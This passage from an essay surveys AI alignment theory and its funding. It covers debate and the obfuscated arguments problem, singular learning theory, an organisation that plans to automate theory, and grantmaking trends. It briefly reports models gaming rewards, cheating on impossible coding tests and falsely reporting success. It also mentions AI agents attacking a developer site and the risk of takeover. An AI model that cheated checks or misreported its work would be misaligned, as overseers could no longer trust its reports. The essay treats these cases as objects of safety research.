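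The theorem assumes that both debaters can work out every intermediate state, which real debaters may not be able to do. Bob may know that Alice's result is wrong without knowing which half contains the error. If he guesses at each of the 20 rounds, his chance of reaching the single bad step is about one in a million.

This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which AISI hoped complexity theorists would solve. Researchers found it in experiments with human debaters. Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that he had hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to run debates between people about physics problems the judges had not seen before. Barnes found and fixed several ways for a dishonest debater to win, until she found one she couldn't fix. The dishonest debater would build a long, plausible argument with a flaw that neither side could locate, then ask why an honest opponent couldn't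 point it out.

Theorists have since looked for versions of debate that avoid the problem. In a comment on one such result, Irving listed three requirements: stability, compactness and "A-provability". Stability means, roughly, that tiny changes in the probability of each step do not change the conclusion. A-provability means that Alice knows how to answer questions about her own claims correctly. He also thought most experiments since Barnes's had been too small or weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so their good results offer little reassurance. Today's models lose accuracy after a couple of exchanges, whereas people can debate for hours.

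Even a perfect debate game would be only part of a safe system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) lists what else is needed for "outer alignment", where training rewards the behaviour people want. Besides a solution to obfuscated arguments, developers would need good human input and a guarantee that the model explores enough strategies during training. Without that guarantee, training might never find the best strategy, even if that strategy is honest.

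### What singular learning theory measures

Whether training finds a particular strategy is a question for learning theory. Timaeus studies it using singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. For example, a model that multiplies its input by a and then by b behaves the same with a = 2 and b = 3 as with a = 1 and b = 6.

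The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ. It describes how quickly the set of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the standard gets stricter. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose loss (average error) is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, ignoring a possible logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant. Take a model with one parameter w. If the loss is w², every w between −√ε and √ε is good enough, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range runs to the fourth root of ε, and λ is 1/4. With ε at 0.0001, the second range is ten times as wide as the first. In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters. In a neural network it can be far smaller, so it is a better measure of how complex a solution really is.

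The learning coefficient matters because of Watanabe's formula for free energy. For a solution with average loss L on n training examples,

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

and a Bayesian learner gives each solution a probability roughly proportional to e^(−F). The first term penalises errors and the second penalises complexity. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but its λ is higher by 50. With 1,000 examples, the complex solution saves 10 on the first term and costs about 345 more on the second, so the learner prefers the simple one. With 100,000 examples, it saves 1,000 and costs about 576. The preference switches at around 54,500 examples, and near that point a little more data can change the model's behaviour suddenly.

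The most interesting case for safety is when training data may fit "answer honestly" and "say what the grader wants to hear" equally well. The losses are then equal, so the odds between the two depend on n raised to the difference in λ. With a million examples and a difference of 1, the simpler solution is favoured by about a million to one, whether or not it is the honest one. If researchers could measure λ for each solution, they might predict which one training would produce, and change the data if it was the wrong one.

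Nobody can do this yet for traits like honesty. In 2024, Timaeus's Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet and several colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer on text and estimated its learning coefficient throughout training. Plateaus in the estimates divided training into stages that were hard to see from the loss alone, and the researchers could tell what the model was learning in each. It first learned which words commonly follow one another, then longer common phrases, then how to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text.

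This supports the claim that λ tracks real changes in what a language model can do. It is weaker evidence for the free-energy formula, because the formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner, whereas companies train networks by gradient descent. Researchers also estimate λ by sampling parameters near the trained ones, and the estimate depends on how they set up the sampling. Timaeus has since applied its methods to models with billions of parameters, according to Resolution. The founders think developers may be able to use the theory to decide when to intervene in training but not what to aim for, and they hope debate will provide the aim.

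### Why theory might be safer to automate

Resolution expects AI systems to do much of this work, and argues mainly that theory makes their work easier to trust. An AI can produce a thousand plausible ideas in the time it takes people to evaluate one. The founders write that for filtering these ideas, a proof is worth a thousand experiments and even a rough proof is worth hundreds.

A second filter could raise the share of candidates that work. Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 changes to training, of which 10 would make models safer. An experiment passes all 10 and wrongly passes a tenth of the other 990. That leaves 109 candidates, of which only 9% work. Theorists then test each candidate in a simplified mathematical model, which also passes all the good ones and a tenth of the bad ones. About 20 candidates remain, and half of them work.

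But the two filters have to make different mistakes. If the experiment and the mathematical model rest on the same false assumption about how networks learn, the same 99 bad ideas may pass both, and the second filter would then raise confidence in those ideas without removing any.

Irving also expects theory to be faster to automate. He told Reed in a podcast interview on 29 June that models do best on tasks where a program can check the answer, and that a proof is such a task. Carlsmith had viewed experiments more favourably, since most empirical alignment work looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. The two positions are partly compatible, because a proof still rests on assumptions that only an experiment can test. The founders accept this and say that even a formal proof about a toy model should be followed by a test.

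Their deeper reason for wanting theory is that experiments on today's models may miss what goes wrong later. Irving expects a "phase shift" when models pass the level at which people can judge their work. He compares it with training a Go program against an opponent of fixed strength. The program learns moves that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. A model trained to satisfy human judges could similarly learn their weaknesses. Nobody can test this on a superintelligent model before one exists, so Resolution plans to study such problems in advance through theory and small experiments designed to reproduce them. Amodei disagreed with Irving about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019, expecting good behaviour in training to generalise as models grew. Better models do tend to generalise better, but Irving notes that released models still game their rewards, even though companies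 have tried hard to stop it.

### What models can already prove

Two years earlier this plan would have been implausible, because AI could not do research mathematics. In its launch announcement, Resolution cited a recent result on the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points, among n points in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. Certain grids give slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that the maximum grows no faster than n raised to a power that approaches 1 as n increases. Mathematicians had been trying to settle the question for 80 years when OpenAI disproved the conjecture, as Shapira reported on the podcast *Doom Debates*. The disproof means that the number of pairs can reach n raised to some fixed power above 1, for arbitrarily large n.

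OpenAI may since have settled a more famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to *anaguma's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI researchers told him that an internal model had produced a proof. The proof is meant to show that solutions can become infinite in finite time even when the force acting on the fluid is smooth. If correct, it resolves a Millennium Prize problem in the negative. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent a year on the same problem with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had published computer-checked proofs of related results.

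The Erdős result alone leaves little doubt that models can find hard proofs. But in both cases, people had already written down the exact question. The founders of Resolution admit that alignment has few questions stated this exactly, and that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. The system behind the Erdős result worked through a large set of well-defined problems on its own, whereas Resolution expects people and models to build a theory together over many rounds. Irving wants mathematicians to try out definitions while AI systems working under them generate conjectures, prove them or look for counterexamples.

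David Lorell's group found models least useful for conceptually new work, which suggests that definitions will remain the bottleneck. RESI's cryptographers offer a more hopeful precedent from their own field, where, according to *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI)*, definitions and constructions develop together and a new protocol can reveal the right concept. If alignment is similar, an AI that quickly shows what follows from a bad definition will help people find a better one, even if it never proposes one.

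### The founders' case against their own plan

Two of Resolution's founders, Irving and Jacob Pfau, helped write the paper by Bowkis and colleagues that warns against trusting automated alignment research. Resolution's plan addresses part of that warning. The paper is about tasks with no clear standard of success, and it gives proving a mathematical result as an example of the opposite, a "crisp" task. A sound proof checker would also stop two kinds of cheating seen on coding tasks from getting a false theorem accepted. When those tasks were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

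The warning applies fully to the decisions surrounding the proof. Someone must decide how far a theorem about an idealised learner applies to a real model, how to combine it with other evidence, and which lines of research deserve more money. Bowkis and colleagues count all three among the tasks that people judge badly, and an organisation with a portfolio of bets has to do the third constantly.

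Debate does not yet help with combining evidence. Existing versions break a claim into steps that are each true or false, and the claim is true if every step is true. A safety assessment depends on probabilities that may all be wrong for the same reason, and no current version handles this satisfactorily. Resolution therefore can't use debate, its best-developed method, to decide whether its research as a whole shows that a model is safe.

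Errors would also carry over from one generation of AI to the next, because each generation would help judge whether its successor is safe. In Irving's example, developers at the superhuman level get capabilities and alignment wrong 20% of the time each. A mistake in capabilities produces a weak model, which people notice and replace, but a mistake in alignment may produce a model that takes over. If the risk were 20% per generation and independent each time, the chance of getting through five generations would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

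Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that would test Resolution's central claim quite directly. One team would have an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would try to find them with AI help. If the second team caught many more errors in collections that included proofs, the case for theory as a filter would be much stronger.

Resolution's founders do not expect any one of their approaches to succeed, and they are not confident that automation will work in time, even with AI systems that have no hidden aims. In the interview, Irving described every area in the portfolio as a "bank shot". Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. These doubts are a reason to fund several approaches, but they also limit what a funder can expect from them. Several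 could fail together if they all need AI systems to do good conceptual work and the systems can't do it.

If the founders find only obstacles, they plan to publicise them as evidence that developers should slow down, which they also count as a possible success. Irving points out that complexity theorists celebrate such results, and that three of the best-known papers on whether P equals NP explain why whole families of proofs cannot work. The plan to publicise obstacles is one reason Resolution is independent of the AI companies. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, agreed in *Import AI 461* that independence would help Resolution raise the alarm about those companies.

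### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Irving defended the plan against Eliezer Yudkowsky in a 90-minute debate at the third ILIAD conference. They began by each stating beliefs they expected the other to reject, while the listener raised a hand high or low to show how much he disagreed. According to gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky first said that aligning superintelligence was "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving raised his hand high. They then discussed how Resolution could make a difference, before turning to scalable oversight in depth.

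Yudkowsky has argued against automated alignment for years, most recently with Nate Soares. In his best argument, he argues that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be more capable than humanity's greatest geniuses, and that nobody should build or trust such an AI until alignment is solved. An AI only as capable as people would be no better at solving it than they are. On this view, more computing power does not help, because nobody could trust the answer of an AI capable enough to solve the problem.

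Irving's best available reply is the principle behind ARIA's gatekeeper, that people can use an AI's proofs without trusting the AI. The Erdős result also weakens the claim that only a system far beyond human genius could contribute anything new, since an AI that nobody considers a superintelligence settled a question that experts had failed to answer for decades. But a proof checker cannot verify that a theorem captures what people mean by "safe", so Yudkowsky's objection applies again if an AI suggests the definition as well as the proof.

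Part of their disagreement is about how accurate the solution has to be. Irving told 80,000 Hours that people will not be able to write down exactly what a superintelligence should want before it is too late. He hopes they won't have to, because a nearly aligned model might help correct its successors so that they behave better. If the solution does have to be precise, he said, "we're not going to make it". Yudkowsky forecasts nearly the same outcome without that condition, and nobody has yet shown whether such precision is needed. Irving wants Resolution to build mathematical models and small experiments in which training can lead to several different outcomes, to see how close to a good outcome training has to start in order to reach it.

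They agree more about policy. Irving said AI development should slow "now", and that the ideal date had already passed. He thinks the training methods that work for alignment may be two to ten times slower than the ones that don't, so companies in a race might not use them. In that case, Resolution's results would be much more useful if governments arranged even a short pause.

### From too slow to urgent

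In 2024 MIRI parted with its theorists because it did not expect significant results in the time available. Two years later, when most forecasts left even less time, Resolution raised $160 million for theory by arguing that superintelligence might be only a few years away. MIRI had based its decision on the pace of a small group of people, whereas Resolution is betting that AI can speed theory up enough to matter within a few years. It is also betting that theory can reveal problems that the companies' experiments on existing models would miss. Nesov had wanted theorists to leave useful fragments for later AI systems, but Resolution hopes to finish some of the work itself.

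The timetable is still very tight. Irving thinks the most likely date for superintelligence is two to three years away. Resolution's staffing target is two years away, so on his forecast it would reach full size at about the time it needed to have succeeded. He answers that ten years is also possible, and that few people have looked for good definitions in this field, so some may be easy to find. He thinks a mathematical model of fast, rule-of-thumb reasoning in AI might take six months to a year. He accepts that the outlook is poor if alignment needs decades of deep theory.

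The older agendas that best meet that condition already have exact questions, or make predictions that researchers can test on small networks this year.

| Agenda | What a program or experiment can check | What people must still judge | Place in Resolution's plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Proofs about the rules, trials with human judges | Whether ideal debaters resemble real models | Initial area |
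| Singular learning theory | Proofs, predictions about training | Whether Bayesian results apply to ordinary training | Initial area |
| Heuristic arguments | Estimates compared with sampling | What counts as a catastrophe | Of interest, with ARC as an ally |
| Computational mechanics | Predicted patterns inside networks | Whether they matter in large models | Of interest, with Simplex as an ally |
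| Agent foundations | Proofs, once someone has chosen the definitions | The definitions | Initial area |
| Proofs about physical systems | Proofs that a controller is safe | Whether the world model is right | Not listed |

Agent foundations is harder to fit into Resolution's plan. Irving includes it among the first areas, along with philosophy, because its researchers have thought about agents that reason about themselves and about where training leads in the limit. Resolution expects to apply some of these ideas to language models and combine them with scalable oversight, which is a much narrower goal than a general theory of agency. Kosoy's regret bounds fit this plan better than most work in the field, since AI could try to prove them as soon as the definitions are settled. Work like the search for a definition to replace the bad one in the five-and-ten problem fits worst, because an AI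 could easily produce hundreds of candidates and there is no test for whether a new definition is the right one.

ARIA's original plan for physical systems needs accurate models of power grids and the people who run them, and faster proofs do little to supply those models. Resolution aims to prove theorems that hold under stated assumptions about training, not guarantees for actual neural networks. It will then try to bring real training closer to those assumptions.

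Irving has said that Resolution would keep its weaker areas going even if timelines became so short that one bet seemed the obvious choice. He gives three reasons: he expects diminishing returns from putting all the computing power into a single area, he thinks people will still disagree about timelines a week before someone trains a superintelligence, and he thinks researchers work better if they know they won't suddenly lose their jobs or resources. This is a sensible way to run an organisation, but it commits Resolution to continuing some research after its expected value has fallen.

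## What funders said they were doing, and what it costs researchers to change direction

Resolution has explained why it would keep its weaker research areas going even if timelines became very short. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has explained less. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger said it was "spreading our bets" on work that seems good across many futures, with no single theory of how to make AI go well. That sounds like a hedge, but Berger did not say how likely he thought each future was or how much of the budget was for each.

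No other large funder of AI safety seems to have published weights for timelines or takeoff either. Funders may well have private weights, but outsiders can't check whether budgets followed them.

Berger had started each of the past few years half expecting AI progress to slow down, but by March 2026 he thought continued fast progress looked like the default. Coefficient Giving had a goal for 2025 of being able to act quickly if timelines turned out to be short, and Claire Zabel was building a team for this. Berger described no matching effort for long timelines. He reported that Ajeya Cotra, Joe Carlsmith and Tom Davidson, three of the funder's longest-serving specialists in AI strategy, had left during 2025. Coefficient now needed researchers who could turn big-picture work on AI into plans for grants.

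*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 post by a Coefficient Giving staff member, provides the clearest link between timelines and spending. As their timelines shortened, Coefficient's AI teams put more effort into spotting gaps and recruiting founders to fill them, and they closed an open call for proposals to free up time. In September they launched *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for people to start ambitious AI safety organisations. This change probably hurts small theory groups, which are more likely to send in an application than to be what a grantmaker is looking for.

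### Which theory Coefficient wanted

Coefficient was more specific about research in early 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. Open Philanthropy wanted to make agents of roughly human ability safe, since these might arrive within a few years. It also wanted to find methods that would still work on superintelligence, which it thought would require "fundamental research toward a more principled theory" of how AI systems behave. It did not say how it would divide the money between these two aims.

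Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to its call for proposals, marks eight areas as favourites, seven of them mainly experimental, and sets a high bar for three others. It treats the theoretical topics very differently from one another.

| Theoretical topic | Priority | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the chance of rare misbehaviour | Favourite, for people with a strong theoretical background | Searching or sampling inputs may miss the worst cases |
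| Why training generalises as it does, including singular learning theory | Ordinary | Experiments alone can't answer some questions |
| The nature of agency and intelligence | High bar | Little progress for the interest it attracts, and hard for the funder to judge |
| New plans for aligning superintelligence | High bar | No clear progress, and hard for the funder to judge |

The first topic is ARC's, and the guide cites a paper by ARC's researchers. The third is agent foundations, which Open Philanthropy said had "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". None of these reasons is about timelines. Open Philanthropy preferred experiments to mathematics wherever an experiment could settle the question, but it expected theory to become more necessary as AI advanced, because people would have more reason to distrust the systems' output.

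In July 2026 the same funder announced its grant to Resolution, whose first research areas include agent foundations. The funder may not have changed its mind about agent foundations. One of its objections had been that its own staff might not recognise a good proposal, and Resolution's research directors now make those judgements instead.

Funders also defend long shots by the size of the possible benefit, which is easy to confuse with hedging. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the original case for funding AI safety was a low probability of a very large outcome. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which grew out of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), calls its approach "hits-based giving" in *Our grantmaking process* and compares it to venture capital. A funder of this kind wants each grant to have a large enough benefit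 if it succeeds, while a hedger wants some grants to succeed in the futures where the others fail. Ten long shots that all depend on AI arriving by 2028 would suit the first funder but not the hedger.

### Twelve recommenders and no common plan

In simplified form, each recommender at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) estimates how much good each additional dollar to an applicant would do, and an algorithm turns these estimates into grants. Nobody designs the portfolio as a whole. The process favours applicants that at least one recommender strongly supports over those that everyone mildly likes.

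Suppose twelve recommenders each control an equal share of the money, and only one thinks agent foundations is the best use of it. Agent foundations gets a twelfth, or about 8%. Under a majority vote, it would get nothing. If SFF invites two such people the next year, the share doubles to about 17%, and if it invites none, the share drops to zero, even if nobody has changed their forecast. This split can look like a hedge, but it depends entirely on who took part.

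SFF's 2026 round shows how much grants can differ from a funder's expectations. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), SFF had twelve recommenders in three tracks and expected one, the Freedom Track, to give $2 million to $4 million. It gave $31.22 million, nearly half of the round's $63.13 million. About 40 other people, called Speculators, can each approve faster grants from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000.

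An occasional SFF recommender, commenting on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, said they had spent a month or two on the job and funded groups that seemed good and short of money. The Coefficient grantmaker replied that, as far as they knew, nearly all SFF grants respond to applications. SFF can therefore sustain work on an unfashionable theory if someone applies and one recommender believes in it, but it doesn't seek out theoretical work that nobody has applied to do.

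In 2025, SFF's awards to Sam Eisenstat and John Wentworth made up about 2.5% of its total. In 2026, SFF recommended another grant to Wentworth, then withdrew it in October over public statements that it said were contrary to its values. It gave no reason related to the research or timelines.

Lightcone Commons, a newer platform modelled on SFF's process, lets several funders split a project's cost while each controls its own money. Manifund lists 15 evaluators and about $45 million for the first round. The evaluators include Soares and Yudkowsky, who lost faith in MIRI's agent foundations team, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who helped write *Logical Induction*. Their disagreement about theory will affect the grants, and they don't have to resolve it first.

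The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which had supported small theory groups such as Dovetail, closed in August 2026. It had given $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, but its public database shows $1.2 million for 2025. Its outgoing managers blamed the closure partly on institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $0.9 million from the LTFF. Individual theorists thus lost a funder they had relied on, at least partly for administrative reasons.

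### More money, and a share that is hard to measure

Funding for AI safety has grown so fast that a theory group could receive a larger grant every year and still get a shrinking share of the total. The funders in Manifund's main table gave about $566 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, though these totals count some money twice because it passes through two funders. To keep its share, a programme would need about 3.3 times its 2025 funding in 2026.

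Coefficient's technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Berger said this was because more capable models had made safety experiments easier, so the field no longer lacked useful research directions, only money and people. The Resolution grant is slightly larger than Coefficient's technical safety grants for all of 2025.

| Grant or total | Amount | Resolution's $160 million as a multiple |
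|---|---|---|
| Coefficient to Redwood Research, November 2025 | $36 million | 4.4 |
| Coefficient to Redwood Research, over two years | more than $70 million | up to 2.3 |
| SFF's main round, 2026 | $63 million | 2.5 |
| Coefficient's technical safety grants, 2024 | $46 million | 3.5 |
| Coefficient's technical safety grants, 2025 | $157 million | 1.02 |
| Coefficient's expected AI grants, 2026 | about $1 billion | 0.16 |

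Redwood Research does mainly empirical work, including research on AI control. It helped OpenAI analyse a July 2026 incident in which AI agents attacked the developer site Hugging Face. Smith reported the $36 million grant, which may be part of the $70 million. On either figure, Coefficient's largest technical grant went to an organisation that wants to automate theory rather than to its best-known empirical grantee.

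Nobody has published theory's share of the total, and any estimate depends mostly on how one counts Resolution. Suppose slow theory received $20 million in 2025, or 3.5% of the total, and that theory grants other than Resolution's doubled to $40 million in 2026. If none of Resolution's $160 million counts as theory, theory's share falls to 2.2% in 2026. If all of it counts, the share rises to 10.8%. But Resolution will also pay for experiments and a great deal of computing. If a quarter of its money goes to theory and it spends the grant over two years, the share is 3.2%, slightly lower than in 2025.

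Other funding for theory remains small. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI that accepts correction, gave $132,000 in its first round to eight of more than 100 applicants.

Low funding in earlier years doesn't necessarily mean that funders had judged the research and rejected it. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its giving for a year or two, and that it had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. The shortage continues. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this job. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could take years to spend because there are so few grantmakers.

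This favours large grants, whatever the subject. Coefficient gave Resolution as much money in one decision as about 2,700 grants of $60,000, the amount the LTFF gave Dovetail. A theorist working alone may go without funding simply because nobody has time to assess a small proposal on a difficult subject.

Some supporters of theory count the growth itself as success. *Regranting in 2026* argues that an early Manifund grant to Timaeus, whose researchers later helped found Resolution, may have been the best AI safety grant of 2023, judged by the money that followed. That measure does not account for whether Timaeus's theory ever makes an AI system safer.

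The growth also depends on how well AI companies do. In October 2026, Manifund founder Austin Chen circulated a list of questions among AI safety strategists, starting with how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported getting an estimate of 10% from Claude, and would have guessed higher. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that much of the wealth of SFF's two funders, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, depended on AI. Moskovitz's fortune also supplies most of Coefficient's money. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, similarly noted that the income of groups that investigate AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth.

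A crash would probably slow AI development, so theory would have less money just when it had more time to pay off. Another commenter on Chen's list thought the loss might not matter much, because funding would be worth less after a crash. That is plausible for urgent work on existing models, but less so for a programme that needs fifteen years. A funder hedging against long timelines would want to keep some money invested outside AI, or pay for several years of theory in advance.

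### What it costs to change direction

Michael Dickens, who reviewed parts of the field for the think tank Rethink Priorities, concluded that much AI safety work is most useful if timelines are longer than 15 years, even though forecasts gave a 25–75% chance of transformative AI within 5 to 10 years. Dickens concentrated on policy advocacy and did not assess alignment research in any detail, so this is weak evidence about theoretical research. If the conclusion is even partly right, one possible explanation for the mismatch is that researchers can't easily change subject.

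The economist Kyle Myers studied the cost of getting scientists to change direction in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), using data on medical research. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes offers grants for topics it has chosen itself. Myers compared these topics with scientists' earlier work and estimated that it took substantially more money to attract people whose work was even slightly less similar. The extra money may still have been worth spending, because more productive scientists tended to pursue these grants.

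The result applies only partly to AI safety. A medical scientist may have a laboratory, trained staff and a good chance of another grant for the old topic. A theorist mainly has to give up knowledge that took years to acquire, and may have no other offer. The large number of applications to AISI's Alignment Project is weak evidence that academics change direction easily, because AISI had chosen problems close to their own subjects and many of them did not have to move far.

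Shorter timelines also leave less time to recover the cost of switching. Suppose a team's present work produces one unit of value a year, new work would produce v units a year, and the team produces nothing for c years while it switches. With T years left, switching is better only if

v(T − c) > T, or equivalently T > vc/(v − 1)

If the new work is twice as valuable and switching takes a year, the team needs more than two years for the switch to be worthwhile. If switching takes three months, it needs just over six months. A theorist who should have switched in 2022 might therefore be right to stay put in late 2026, if the shortest forecasts are correct. The case for staying is weaker for a programme that is worth nothing until it is complete. If such a programme can't finish in time, its researchers lose nothing by stopping.

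Psychologists have found that people also continue for worse reasons. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a company's finance director. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million in research funds, while for others somebody else had already chosen. After learning how the chosen division had done, the students split another $20 million between the two. When that division had done badly, students gave it about $13 million if they had chosen it themselves and about $9.4 million if somebody else had.

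In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people whether a company should spend its last $1 million of research money on a plane invisible to radar, although a rival was already selling a better one. When the company had already spent $9 million on the plane, 41 of 48 people said yes, compared with 10 of 60 when it had spent nothing.

These experiments used imaginary money and participants with no career at stake, so the numbers are not a guide to how much a real funder would overspend. In two cases in this field, backers ended projects instead of overspending on them. Soares and Yudkowsky closed a team they had sponsored, and ARIA cancelled its largest award, though before spending the money.

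Staw's result suggests that who decides on a renewal matters. SFF's recommenders change, so many of them have no earlier decision of their own to defend. A permanent grantmaker has one, but can also save work by renewing. Berger noted that creating a new grantee takes far more work per dollar at first than expanding an existing one. With so few grantmakers, a theory group could keep its funding for years because it is familiar and easy to renew, even if nobody commits the sunk cost fallacy.

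### Teams that employers can redirect

AI companies can change what their own researchers do without waiting for a grant to end. By late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, had turned from trying to reverse-engineer networks to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) defines this as using lightweight tools on concrete safety problems and checking on test tasks whether the tools work. One such tool is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity and might detect a hidden goal. The reviewers estimated that 30–60 people across the field worked this way, still far fewer than worked on reverse engineering.

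There were reasons to change besides short timelines. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy observed that interpretability had found few practical uses so far and had seldom beaten methods that look only at a model's inputs and outputs.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change on 3 December 2026, when Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it would shift from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that can be useful within 18 months. Complete explanations had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was going well. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its released models, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to serve as a main defence. The 18-month limit is more definite than anything the large philanthropic funders have published about how long they will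 wait for results.

These teams kept their salaries, colleagues and computing power when they changed direction, so the switch may have taken them months rather than years. Their new work was also close to their old work, since someone who has spent years studying a network's internal activity already knows most of what is needed to build a probe. A mathematician who works on tiling agents would have much more to learn and would also have to find a new employer. How fast the companies changed direction is therefore a poor guide to how fast independent theorists could.

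As companies turn to work with quick results, they leave more of the long-term research to outsiders, who have fewer secure jobs. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) complained that jobs and funding in AI safety already discourage ambitious research, and thanked people who had tried it and failed. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, was grateful for only some of these attempts. He was glad that ARC had attempted its theoretical work, but thought that reverse-engineering neural networks had probably been bad for the field because of what those researchers could have done instead. He wished they had become pragmatic sooner.
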